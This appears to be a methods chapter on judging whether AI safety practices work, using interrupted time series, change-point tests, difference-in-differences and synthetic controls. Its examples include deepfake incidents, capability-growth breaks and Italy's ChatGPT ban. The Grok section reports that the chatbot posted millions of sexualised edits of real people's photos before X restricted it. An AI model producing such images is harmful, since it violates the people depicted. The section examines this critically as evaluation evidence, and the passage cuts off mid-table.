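Some of the 22 events happened too close together to count as separate experiments. A US executive order and a G7 code of conduct both appeared on 30 October 2023, and the Bletchley Declaration followed two days later. The windows around Facebook's contest and the California law also share most of their months, so the same few incidents account for both apparent rises.

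TikTok's policy update has the lowest p-value in the table, but the comparison uses only six numbers, three monthly values before the update and three after. A difference of 1.78 gives a p-value of 0.002 only if the values within each window typically vary by no more than about 0.3 standard deviations. That p-value is after correction, so the uncorrected one must have been lower, which requires even less variation. Three months in a row with the same tiny count would produce such steady values.

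The monthly averages of 0.2 to 0.3 add up to only about a dozen incidents in four and a half years. If incidents occur independently at 0.3 a month, 41% of three-month periods have none. An autumn with no incidents after TikTok's update would therefore not have been unusual, even if the policy had no effect.

At such low counts, the signal depends heavily on how zeros are handled. It is the logarithm of the observed count minus the logarithm of the expected count, but zero has no logarithm, so a month without incidents needs a substitute value. The published formula does not include one. Going from one incident to none lowers the signal by 0.7 before standardisation if the substitute is 0.5, and by 2.3 if it is 0.1. Standardising the signal reduces this difference but doesn't remove it.

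The timing also fits causes other than TikTok's policy. Abraham and colleagues searched the series for breaks using an algorithm that had no information about the policy, and found that the low period began in July 2020, a month before the August update. A one-month difference proves little in such sparse data, but it leaves room for any other cause that began that summer. The series also counts deepfake incidents everywhere, while TikTok's rules apply only to its own platform. A count of incidents on TikTok would be a much better test.

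The curved trend behind the expected counts is also a weakness because it is fitted to the whole period from 2017 to 2025, and a trend that includes the months after a practice begins absorbs part of the practice's effect. In the first worked example, fitting one straight line to all 36 months and comparing the leftover errors would show a fall of 2.7 incidents a month instead of 9.25. The problem is smaller for TikTok because a smooth curve over 103 months changes little within a six-month comparison. But the curve could hide the effect of a law that permanently reduced deepfakes.

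Abraham and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They call their results descriptive evidence, because nobody assigned the policies at random and the windows may overlap with other events or existing trends. They also warn that early deepfake incidents received less news coverage, so the database probably misses many of them. Elsewhere they write that TikTok's early intervention "did work", but their more cautious description fits the data better.

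### The limits on Grok's image editing

In January 2026, the social network X restricted image editing by Grok, a chatbot made by X's parent company, xAI. Users could ask Grok's account on X to alter photos of real people, and it posted the results publicly. Outsiders could therefore count the images every day, which is rarely possible with an AI product.

Grok posted far more images after 31 December, when Elon Musk, who runs both companies, shared an image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. The average rose from about 35,000 images a day to 490,000. The daily count peaked at nearly 600,000, according to The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images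 in days*.

X first limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, on 8 January according to Conger and colleagues and on 9 January according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Then on 14 January, X said it had introduced measures to stop Grok editing images of real people in revealing clothing, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026). DW adds that these measures covered paying users too, and that X blocked the generation of such images in places where they are illegal.

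The first restriction should reduce the number of images but leave the sexualised share roughly unchanged, unless paying users want different images than other users do. The second should lower that share.

The best evidence about the share comes from *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics. In a sample of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, 53% showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January, the figure was below 10%. A drop this large is very unlikely to be sampling error, and falling use alone cannot explain it because the figure is a share of images rather than a count.

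However, AI Forensics collected the later sample on or before the day X announced the second restriction. X may have switched on the new measures earlier, which would fit its statement that it had already implemented them. Paying users may also have made different requests. People may also have become more careful after Musk threatened consequences for illegal images on 3 January and British regulators opened an investigation on 12 January.

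A daily series of the share could help separate these explanations. New technical measures should cause a sharp drop on the day X switched them on, while a change in the mix of users should appear on 8 or 9 January. Growing caution would probably produce a slower decline from 3 January. Two samples almost two weeks apart cannot distinguish these patterns.

The effect on the number of images is harder to measure. Conger and colleagues write that the first restriction reduced it significantly, but they give no figure in their text. AI Forensics found that verified (paying) users accounted for 22% of images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had continued at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the total would have fallen by roughly 78%, to about 108,000 a day, which is still three times the level before Musk's post.

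Comparing actual counts with this prediction would not be enough to estimate the effect, because it is unclear what the counts would have been without the intervention. The fad was only nine days old and might have faded on its own. Extending its rising trend would make almost any later count look like a success. The quieter days before the fad included Christmas, so they are a poor guide to normal use.

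An evaluator could still learn a lot from daily data. The Times got its counts from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, so the evaluator could probably assemble a longer series. Leaving out 8 and 9 January would deal with the disagreement over the first date. The regression would need a separate level change for each restriction, but with only about five days between the two restrictions, it could not reliably estimate a change in slope after the first.

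The evaluator would also have to classify images the same way throughout. The Times estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, put the share at 65% using a broader definition that included men and children. Switching from the Center's measure to the Times's would produce a fall of more than a third even if the images stayed the same. Even a consistent measure can miss a change in behaviour. After the second restriction, Grok mostly did not fulfil requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

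A series from X would also miss images made in Grok's own app and website, which the restrictions did not cover. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. There is no comparable sample from before the restrictions, so this does not show that users moved from X to the app and website. Testing for such a move would require daily counts from xAI, because outsiders cannot see the images users generate in private.

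## Change-point methods when the date is uncertain

An interrupted time series analysis needs a start date, but for many AI safety practices the log gives only a range. A date that is wrong by a few months can shrink the estimated effect, change its shape or reverse its sign.

Suppose incidents hold steady at 100 a month until a practice immediately cuts them to 90. An evaluator dates the practice six months too early, then compares the monthly averages for the twelve months before and after that date. The later period contains six months at 100 and six at 90, so the measured fall is 5 instead of 10. Dating the practice six months too late also gives a fall of 5, because half of the earlier period already includes the effect.

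Segmented regression can produce larger errors because it also fits slopes. With the early date, it would show incidents rising by about two in the first month, then falling by 1.3 a month, so the step would look like a gradual improvement that is still under way. With the late date and only a twelve-month baseline, the earlier trend slopes downwards, and extending it gives a projection far below the real counts. Incidents would average ten a month above that projection over the following year, so the practice would appear to have added as many incidents as it actually prevented.

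### Three ways to handle an uncertain date

The evaluator can repeat the estimate for every plausible date, put a probability on each date, or estimate the date from the data. In an invented example, the counts for twelve months are 52, 48, 51, 49, 50, 53, 47, 42, 38, 41, 39 and 40. The practice began in one of months 5 to 9, but the log doesn't record which. The squared error in the table is the sum of the squared differences between each count and the average for its period.

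| First month of the practice | Average before | Average after | Change | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.0 | 43.8 | −6.3 | 226 |
| 6 | 50.0 | 42.9 | −7.1 | 181 |
| 7 | 50.5 | 41.2 | −9.3 | 68 |
| 8 | 50.0 | 40.0 | −10.0 | 38 |
| 9 | 49.0 | 39.5 | −9.5 | 89 |

Repeating the estimate for each possible date gives a range from −6.3 to −10. Incidents fell whichever date is right, so only the size of the fall is uncertain. This is the simplest way to handle an uncertain date and the hardest to abuse, provided the evaluator reports the result for every date. OpenAI's two-week training pause has 16 possible start days, so a daily series would need 16 estimates.

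Each possible date can be given a probability based on how well it fits the data. If the five months are equally likely at the outset and the counts vary around their average with a standard deviation of three, Bayes' rule gives month 8 a probability of 80%, month 7 15% and month 9 5%. The average of the estimates, weighted by these probabilities, is a change of −9.9. The log can also supply unequal starting probabilities. If a press report makes month 7 three times as likely as any other month at the outset, its final probability rises to 34% and that of month 8 falls to 62%.

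The third response is to choose the date with the lowest squared error, which is month 8. This is the only option when there is no log, but it has the serious drawback of favoring dates with large effects. Month 8 also has the largest fall in the table, because a large difference between the two averages reduces the error. Searching for the best date will therefore find an apparent effect even in random noise.

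### Testing a date chosen from the data

*The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001), a review that uses US labour productivity as its example, treats testing for a break and estimating its date as separate tasks. The test needs a stricter significance threshold when the date comes from the data. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) explains that the usual threshold fails because, if there was no break, there is no correct date at which to run an ordinary test.

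His solution works in four steps:

1. Choose the candidate dates, leaving out those close to either end of the series.
2. For each date, fit the model with a break and calculate a test statistic, which measures how much the break improves the fit.
3. Keep the largest statistic.
4. Compare it with the values that the largest statistic would reach by chance in a series without a break.

The last step considerably raises the value that the statistic must exceed to be significant at the 5% level. The table gives these values, taken from the corrected figures that Andrews (2003) published under the same title. A change in level alone involves one parameter, while a change in level and slope involves two.

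| Dates searched | One parameter | Two parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One date, fixed in advance | 3.79 | 5.97 |
| Middle 20% of the series | 6.40 | 9.13 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

The critical values in the table come from simulations. For one parameter at a fixed date, the exact value is 3.84. An evaluator who searched the middle 70% of a long series but still used 3.84 would find a false break about 40% of the time. A log that narrows the search from the middle 70% to the middle fifth lowers the critical value from 8.68 to 6.40, so the test can detect a smaller effect.

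In the invented series, the squared error is 330 without a break and 38 with a break in month 8. Dividing the difference by the remaining variance, 3.8, gives a statistic of about 77, far above anything in the table. But the table is meant for long series, so it can't be applied literally to twelve months of data. It is also meant for regressions without a time trend, which rules out most incident and capability series.

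Simulation avoids both problems. The evaluator generates thousands of series with the same length, trend and autocorrelation as the real one but no break, then runs the entire search on each. If the search finds a break at least as strong as the one it found in the real series in 2% of them, the p-value is 0.02.

### Several breaks

A practice can change a series more than once, such as when a developer extends it in stages. The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method that finds, for each number of breaks, the dates that give the lowest total squared error. It then tests whether adding another break improves the fit by more than chance would. To save computation, a computer can calculate the error of each stretch of the series once and combine the results. Sixty monthly values can be cut into four stretches in 32,509 ways, but they contain only 1,830 different stretches.

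Extra breaks never make the fit worse, so every method needs a rule for stopping. Many common methods, as Maidstone, Hocking and colleagues point out in *On optimal multiple changepoint algorithms for large data*, amount to minimising a cost over all the ways of dividing the series. With a fixed penalty for each break, the cost is:

*total error + penalty × number of breaks*

Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley introduced a fast way to find the exact minimum in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011). Their algorithm, PELT (pruned exact linear time), moves through the series one observation at a time and permanently discards earlier dates that can no longer be the most recent break in the best solution. Under mild conditions, its computing time grows in proportion to the length of the series, while the time for other exact methods can grow with the square or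 cube of that length.

The penalty determines how many breaks the method finds. In the invented series, the first break lowers the squared error by 292, and a second lowers it by at most 10.5. Any penalty between those values gives a single break in month 8. A penalty of 5 would add breaks that only fit noise, and a penalty of 300 would miss the real one. An evaluator who has not fixed the penalty in advance should show the results for a range of penalties.

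PELT's speed is useful for hourly or daily monitoring logs but makes no difference for a capability series with a few dozen records. Its standard versions also assume that observations are independent, so they can flag a run of high months caused by autocorrelation as a break.

### An estimated start date in health care

*A Robust Interrupted Time Series Model for Analyzing Complex Healthcare Intervention Data* (Cruz, Bender and Ombao, 2017) uses an interrupted time series model that estimates the date of the change from the data. The paper studies four hospital units that formally adopted a new way of delivering care in July 2010. For each unit, the researchers fitted the model at a set of candidate months around July and kept the month with the highest likelihood, which is the month that made the observed data most probable. The model also lets autocorrelation and variability differ before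 and after the change.

A search like this can allow for a delayed effect, but the estimated change came early in three of the four units, in January, February and May, and only the fourth had an estimated change in July. Staff may have adopted the new methods before the formal start, or the search may have picked up an unrelated event earlier in the year. The outcome data cannot show which explanation is right, but a record of when each unit hired and trained its staff might.

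Cruz and colleagues caution that a causal claim may require a date fixed in advance. For an AI safety practice, a sensible compromise is to report the effect estimated at a fixed date as the main result and use the break date estimated from the data as a check. If the best-fitting break falls before the practice could have affected anyone, that is evidence against the practice having caused it.

The candidate change points should be dates from the intervention log, not every date in the series. Slides on interrupted time series from Kaiser Foundation Health Plan (2026) list "a known change point or set of possible change points" among the design's requirements.

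### Breaks near the end of a series

A break near either end of a series is hard to find because there are few observations on one side of it. If the last month is unusually low, a break just before it fits that month perfectly, whatever the cause, so Andrews leaves out the dates near the ends. With 15% of the dates left out at each end, a search over 60 months cannot detect a break in the last nine months.

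This is a serious limitation because recent practices are the ones people most want to evaluate. A slope change takes especially long to detect. If growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) slowed from 14 points a year to 10, the record score would be one point below its old trend after three months. The uncertainty interval for Claude Fable 5, which held the record in the summer of 2026, extends about three points in each direction. A search in late 2026 would therefore probably miss a slowdown that began that summer, and finding no break would be very weak evidence that the summer's pauses had no effect.

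### The acceleration of 2024

The best-studied break in an AI series is a change in the growth of the ECI, and it did not come from a safety practice. Epoch AI looked for this break using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept the 17 models that set a record and tried 5,000 break dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the dates, each time fitting two straight lines that meet at the break.

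Squared error was lowest with the change point at 8 April 2024. Growth was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, an increase of 85%, which Epoch rounds to 90%. For METR's time horizon, Epoch estimates a 40% acceleration, dated to October 2024.

To check whether the ECI break justified the added complexity, Epoch compared the broken line with a single straight line on two standard scores, AIC and BIC. Both add a penalty for each parameter to a measure of error, and lower is better. The broken line scored 43.6 on AIC, against 48.8 for the straight line, and 47.0 on BIC, against 50.4. Epoch then drew 2,000 random resamples of the record-setting models. The broken line scored better on AIC in 90% of them and on BIC in about 80%.

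These scores imply a test statistic of about 9.2, which is well above 3.84 but barely above 9.11, Andrews's 5% critical value for one parameter and a search over the middle 80% of a series. The comparison is rough because Epoch's series had only 17 points and a trend, but it suggests that this series, taken alone, provides moderate evidence of a break.

The estimated break date of 8 April is very uncertain, with Epoch's 90% interval running from March 2023 to August 2024. Its interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Only six of the 17 records came before the estimated break, and one of them, set by GPT-4, stood for almost a year. Epoch's interval for GPT-4's score is 18 points wide, which is more than two years of growth at the pace before the break.

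Even this wide interval may be in the wrong place, because Epoch's two lines have to meet and so can't fit a sudden jump. The interval ends in August 2024, the month before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Taken literally, that would rule them out as the cause of the acceleration. But if scores jumped in September, the best-fitting broken line would have to steepen earlier to pass near the points on both sides.

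A later analysis suggests that this is what happened. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to record-setting reasoning models and another to record-setting models without reasoning. The non-reasoning line rose by only 6 points a year. When the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line was almost five points above it. Extended backwards, the lines cross in February 2024, seven months before that release. A broken line that allows no jump could therefore put the break in the spring even if the cause arrived in the autumn.

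### A break, a jump or a smooth curve

Epoch's search compared the broken line only with a straight one, and Epoch acknowledges that it did not test a smooth exponential. This matters because the search will return a date even if progress speeds up gradually and there is no break to find. For evenly spaced data from a quadratic curve, the best single break falls in the middle of the period. April 2024 is slightly past the middle of Epoch's four years.

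Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) made a fairer comparison. It tested eight curves, which differ in when progress changes, on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks.

| Curves | Form of progress | Is there a date to find? |
|---|---|---|
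| One straight line | Constant | No |
| Piecewise line | Constant, with at most one change of pace | Yes, if it includes a break |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump and a change of pace with the new type of model | Yes, the arrival of that type |
| Log-augmented line, quadratic, power law, exponential and hyperbola | Gradually faster | No |

Epoch tested the curves on held-out data. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores, then refitted the curves after adding each further observation until the end of the series. The main measure was the average prediction error over the six months after each cut-off. A curve with more parameters gains nothing by fitting noise in the old data, since that noise does not help predict new scores.

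On the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. These conclusions held when Epoch prepared the data in four ways, for example by using all main releases from three companies instead of only record-setting models.

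On each of the three measures that accelerated, several smooth curves predicted almost as well as the separate lines, so the comparison did not settle the dispute over the curve's shape. Epoch concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate. Progress sped up relative to a straight line, but we cannot tell from these data whether it did so at a particular moment.

Newer data can also help distinguish a real break from smooth acceleration. If progress is accelerating smoothly, the estimated break should move later each time the evaluator adds data, and growth should keep speeding up after 2024. A real break should stay where it is. In Epoch's September 2026 data, the record grew by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, released in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. These nearly identical rates fit a single change better than continuing acceleration,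 though the margin of error around Fable 5's score does not rule out modest acceleration.

### The sigmoid reading

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted one to the time horizons of 15 leading models in METR's data. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. METR had fitted the same kind of curve and placed the inflection far in the future.

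The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. Their curve has an extra parameter, and they scored it on the same data they used to fit it. They also fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of minutes.

This last difference has a large effect because the sum of squared errors in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest few models and hardly at all on the fit to the previous five years. Missing a horizon of 162 minutes by 10% adds about 262 to the sum. Predicting 0.4 minutes for a model with a horizon of 0.04 minutes adds only 0.13, even though the prediction is wrong by a factor of ten.

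Later results contradict the simple sigmoid. It levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so the best horizons in June 2025, around 100 minutes, imply a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. METR measured 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, though with a wide margin of error, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

The paper's second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies one sigmoid for the underlying model by another for reasoning, so growth can look exponential as long as a new technology takes off while the previous one levels off. The estimated inflection points were November 2024 for underlying models and June 2026 for reasoning. Until July 2026, its forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month doubling curve. Mythos Preview exceeded both the forecast and METR's curve. Ge and colleagues presented their work as showing that forecasts of exponential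 growth are fragile, but their own forecast proved fragile in the same way. The general argument still holds, because a further breakthrough would start another sigmoid.

### From a date to a cause

Agreement that progress sped up in 2024 would not identify the cause, because within a few months developers began releasing reasoning models, used more reinforcement learning in the later stages of training, and used more computing power on each answer. Epoch AI notes that its split between reasoning and non-reasoning models does not cleanly separate these changes. In its September analysis, it counts every model after GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a reasoning model.

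The pace of progress nearly doubled and has stayed faster for years, a much larger effect than a two-week training pause could plausibly have. If the date of even that break doesn't show which of three simultaneous changes caused it, a break that coincides with a safety practice is weak evidence that the practice caused it.

WeirdML V2, the measure that did not accelerate, may be more informative than the date of the acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models. One would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning on checkable tasks drove much of the acceleration. But Epoch had only about a year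 of WeirdML results from before the first reasoning models, so progress on WeirdML may also have accelerated by an amount too small to detect.

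## Comparison groups, difference-in-differences and synthetic controls

An interrupted time series estimates the counterfactual from earlier data in the same series, so the estimated effect of a practice includes the effects of anything else that changed when it began. A comparison group can remove some of this bias. If a developer's incidents fall after it introduces a filter, and incidents at a similar developer without the filter fall just as much, the filter probably did little.

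### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in a treated one. The simplest version needs only four numbers, one for each group before and after the treatment. The example here uses invented monthly incident counts for two developers.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that introduces a filter | 40 | 44 | +4 |
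| Developer without a filter | 30 | 42 | +12 |

The estimated effect is 4 − 12 = −8, or eight incidents prevented each month. Simpler comparisons miss this reduction and make the filter appear to have added incidents. It appears to have added four a month if we only compare the first developer's record before and after the filter, and two if we only compare the two developers afterwards.

The estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that incidents at the first developer would also have risen by 12 without the filter. The two developers can have different numbers of incidents, as long as the change would have been the same without the filter. Nobody can test this assumption directly because the first developer did use the filter. Evaluators usually check whether the groups moved in parallel before the practice began. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though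 still unproven.

Whether trends are parallel also depends on whether change is measured in counts or percentages. Incidents at the second developer rose by 12, which was a 40% increase. A 40% rise at the first developer would have taken it to 56, so the filter would have prevented 12 incidents instead of eight. The two estimates are the same if both developers start at the same level, so it helps to choose a comparison developer of similar size.

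With more groups and more months, evaluators usually run a regression:

*Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + δDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ*

Here αᵢ is the usual level of developer *i*, and λₜ is the shift shared by all developers in month *t*. Dᵢₜ is one while developer *i* has the practice in force and zero otherwise, and δ is the effect of the practice. Economists call this a two-way fixed effects regression. For the four numbers above, it gives δ = −8.

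### Synthetic controls

Often no single untreated unit resembles the treated one. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, faced this problem when studying Proposition 99, a large tobacco control programme that California introduced in 1988. They compared California with an average of other states, weighted to match California before the programme. They estimate that by 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs of cigarettes per person each year than they would have without the programme.

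The untreated units form the donor pool, and their weighted average is the synthetic control. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. The next table shows invented incident rates for three donors and one treated developer, which begins a practice in quarter 4.

| Quarter | Donor P | Donor Q | Donor R | Synthetic control | Treated developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 40 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
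| 2 | 12 | 28 | 40 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 36 | 40 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 44 | 42 | 26 | 24 | −2 |
| 5 | 24 | 52 | 42 | 31 | 27 | −4 |

Weights of 75% for P, 25% for Q and zero for R exactly reproduce the treated developer's rate in the first three quarters. The estimated effect is the gap that opens afterwards, which averages three incidents. Difference-in-differences with all three donors weighted equally would give an effect of only −1.2, because the donors' average was not rising at the same pace as the treated developer's rate.

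In practice, a perfect match is rare, so a computer looks for the weights *W* that minimise a distance:

*√[(X₁ − X₀W)′ V (X₁ − X₀W)]*

X₁ lists the treated unit's characteristics before the practice, including some or all of its earlier outcomes, and X₀ lists the same characteristics for the donors. *V* sets how much each characteristic counts. Abadie and colleagues choose the *V* whose synthetic control best tracks the treated unit's outcome in the years before the intervention. All of this can be done with data from before the intervention, so an evaluator can fix the weights before seeing the result, which removes one opportunity to steer it.

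In real data, a match over three quarters would be poor evidence because the weights can fit noise. The method's bias is small only if the earlier period is long relative to the size of the random shocks. Abadie and colleagues also advise against using a synthetic control when the fit is poor. A poor fit is likely if the treated unit lies outside the range of the donors, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest component.

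Placebo tests show how unusual the gap is. The evaluator pretends that each donor adopted the practice on the same date, builds a synthetic control for it from the other units, and measures the gap. Some donors will be hard to match even before that date, so evaluators usually divide the average squared gap after the date by the average squared gap before it. If the real adopter has the largest ratio among 20 units, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. This assumes that every unit was equally likely to have the largest ratio if the practice had no effect.

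### Two variants, and three answers from one dataset

Yiqing Xu's generalised synthetic control, proposed in 2017, uses the untreated units to estimate hidden factors that move every series, such as worldwide interest in a new product. It then uses data from before the treatment to estimate how strongly the treated unit responds to each factor, and projects the path that unit would have followed without treatment. The method allows one news event to affect two countries to different degrees, whereas ordinary difference-in-differences assumes that it affects them equally.

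Synthetic difference-in-differences combines difference-in-differences with synthetic controls. It weights the donors so that their average moves in parallel with the treated group before the change, even if at a different level. It also gives more weight to earlier quarters that resemble the later ones.

The choice of method can completely change the result. Quispe and Grijalba (2024), in *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity*, applied three methods to the same GitHub data to compare 120 countries where ChatGPT was available at launch with 27 where it was not. Asterisks mark statistically significant estimates.

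| Outcome per 100,000 people | Baseline average | Difference-in-differences | Synthetic control | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code uploads | 742 | +899* | +595 | +646* |
| Projects | 1,098 | +1,657* | +465 | +205 |
| Developers | 527 | +579* | +14 | +52 |

The difference-in-differences estimate implies that ChatGPT more than doubled the number of developers, which is hard to believe. Giving more weight to countries and quarters that provide a better match reduces the estimate by about 90%. The countries with access were probably already gaining developers faster than the others, so the parallel-trends assumption failed. Quispe and Grijalba's abstract nevertheless reports a significant positive effect on all three outcomes, although only the least credible method supports this for projects and developers.

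The paper describes 13 quarters of data, ending in early 2023, but its 2,352 observations would give each of the 147 countries 16 quarters, so it is unclear how long the comparison continues after the launch.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The clearest use of these methods on an AI restriction concerns Italy, whose data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban late that month. The ban suits a comparison with other countries unusually well because, as Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, the regulator was enforcing privacy law rather than responding to ChatGPT's economic effects, it gave no warning, and many Italians were already using the product.

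Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied 1,786 GitHub users in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France. They used difference-in-differences to compare the Monday and Tuesday before the ban with the same weekdays after it. Their preferred measure was whether a user published a release, a finished version of a program, on a given day.

Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%, a drop of about half. Over the next three working days, the estimated fall was 0.3 points and not significant. Users without an affiliation showed no significant change at any point.

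The headline figure of 50% is very uncertain, with a margin of error from roughly 10% to 90%. Total activity, uploads and a broader measure of output did not change significantly in either group, so only one of eight estimates for those two days passed the 5% threshold. If the eight estimates were independent and the ban had no effect, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least one would pass.

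Kreitmeir and Raschky then applied the generalised synthetic control to daily data for 25 EU countries to study how people got around the ban. On the first working day, Google searches in Italy about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location, rose by 52 percentage points relative to synthetic Italy. The average rise over the working week was 21 points. These are points on Google's normalised index of search interest, not percentages of all searches.

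The number of people using Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, is a closer measure of actual behaviour than the number searching for a VPN. Use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 10% over the week (p = 0.039), while use of its ordinary ones barely changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that programmers lost time finding a way around the block and then returned to normal. The timing fits this explanation, but the study did not observe whether the programmers whose output fell were the people who looked for VPNs.

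### What later studies changed

A year later, the same researchers replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They studied 36,358 users, added Spain to the comparison countries, and used four working days on each side of the ban, but no longer reported releases separately. The ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although Italians became less likely to close issues, which are reports of bugs and other tasks.

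Less experienced users (those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later) became 8% to 9% more likely to produce something on a given day. Their accepted contributions to projects also rose. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been distracting novices or giving them faulty code that they could not easily correct.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed developers for 16 weeks and came to a different conclusion. Losing access to ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4%, and novices' productivity had benefited most from using it.

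| Study | Users | Comparison countries | Period | Result of losing access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) | 8,193 | Austria, France | Two working days on each side | Releases fell by about half among affiliated users |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | 36,358 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days on each side | No significant overall effect on output; novices produced more |
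| Bonabi and colleagues (2025) | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Productivity fell by 6.4% |

The longest study is the best guide to what a four-week ban does, because software takes weeks to design, write and test. But the studies also use different comparison countries and measures, so the length of the period may not fully explain why they disagree. A longer period can also include holidays that only some of the countries observe. The ban covered 25 April, a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France.

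The 2024 result for all users depends on how the model handles trends. The main version includes separate straight-line trends for Italy and the comparison countries, which are hard to estimate from eight days of data, and it shows no clear effect. Without those trends, Italians became 5% more likely to produce something, an increase that is significant at the 1% level. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe their estimates as stable across these versions, which is fair for novices but not for users as a whole.

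Their placebo test gives another reason for doubt. They pretended that the ban had begun a week early and found mostly insignificant effects. The exception was the rate of accepted contributions, which fell in Italy in the week before the real ban. That week is also the baseline for the main comparison, so part of the later rise in this rate, their most statistically secure result for novices, may be a return to normal.

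All three samples contain thousands of people, but only one country imposed the ban. Abadie and colleagues warn that ordinary standard errors omit uncertainty about whether the comparison group could have reproduced the treated unit's path. Clustering errors by user, as Kreitmeir and Raschky do, allows for differences among programmers but not for another event in Italy that week. With three comparison countries, a country-level placebo test could not give a p-value below 1/4, however many programmers were in the data.

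These studies measure the effect of losing access to a product, not the effect of a safety practice. The regulator was protecting personal data, and the studies measured programmers' work rather than harm from AI. Programmers could also still get AI assistance during the ban, because GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard remained available. The rise in circumvention is the most important finding for safety. A restriction that nominally covers a whole country may reduce use much less in practice, and the users most determined to get around it may also be the most likely to cause incidents.

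### Staggered adoption of safety frameworks

Large AI developers published their first safety frameworks at different times, which might seem to provide a natural experiment. The table gives the month each of seven companies published its first framework.

| Developer | Framework | First published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (beta version) | December 2023 |
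| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025 as a draft, August 2025 in final form |

The publication dates cluster in February 2025 because 16 companies, including all seven parent companies in the table, promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks in time for the next summit, which took place in Paris that February. Publication is also an imperfect start date. When Google DeepMind published its framework, the company said it aimed to implement it fully by early 2025.

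A two-way fixed effects regression on all seven companies can give a misleading estimate if the companies adopt a practice at different times. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that the estimate is an average of many two-group comparisons, some of which use early adopters as the comparison group for later ones. If the effect on the early adopters is still growing, the regression treats that growth as part of the normal trend.

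In the next example, both developers would have had 100 incidents a quarter without a framework. Developer A adopts one in quarter 2 and developer B in quarter 3. Each framework prevents 10 incidents in its first quarter and 30 in its second.

| Quarter | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 70 | 90 |

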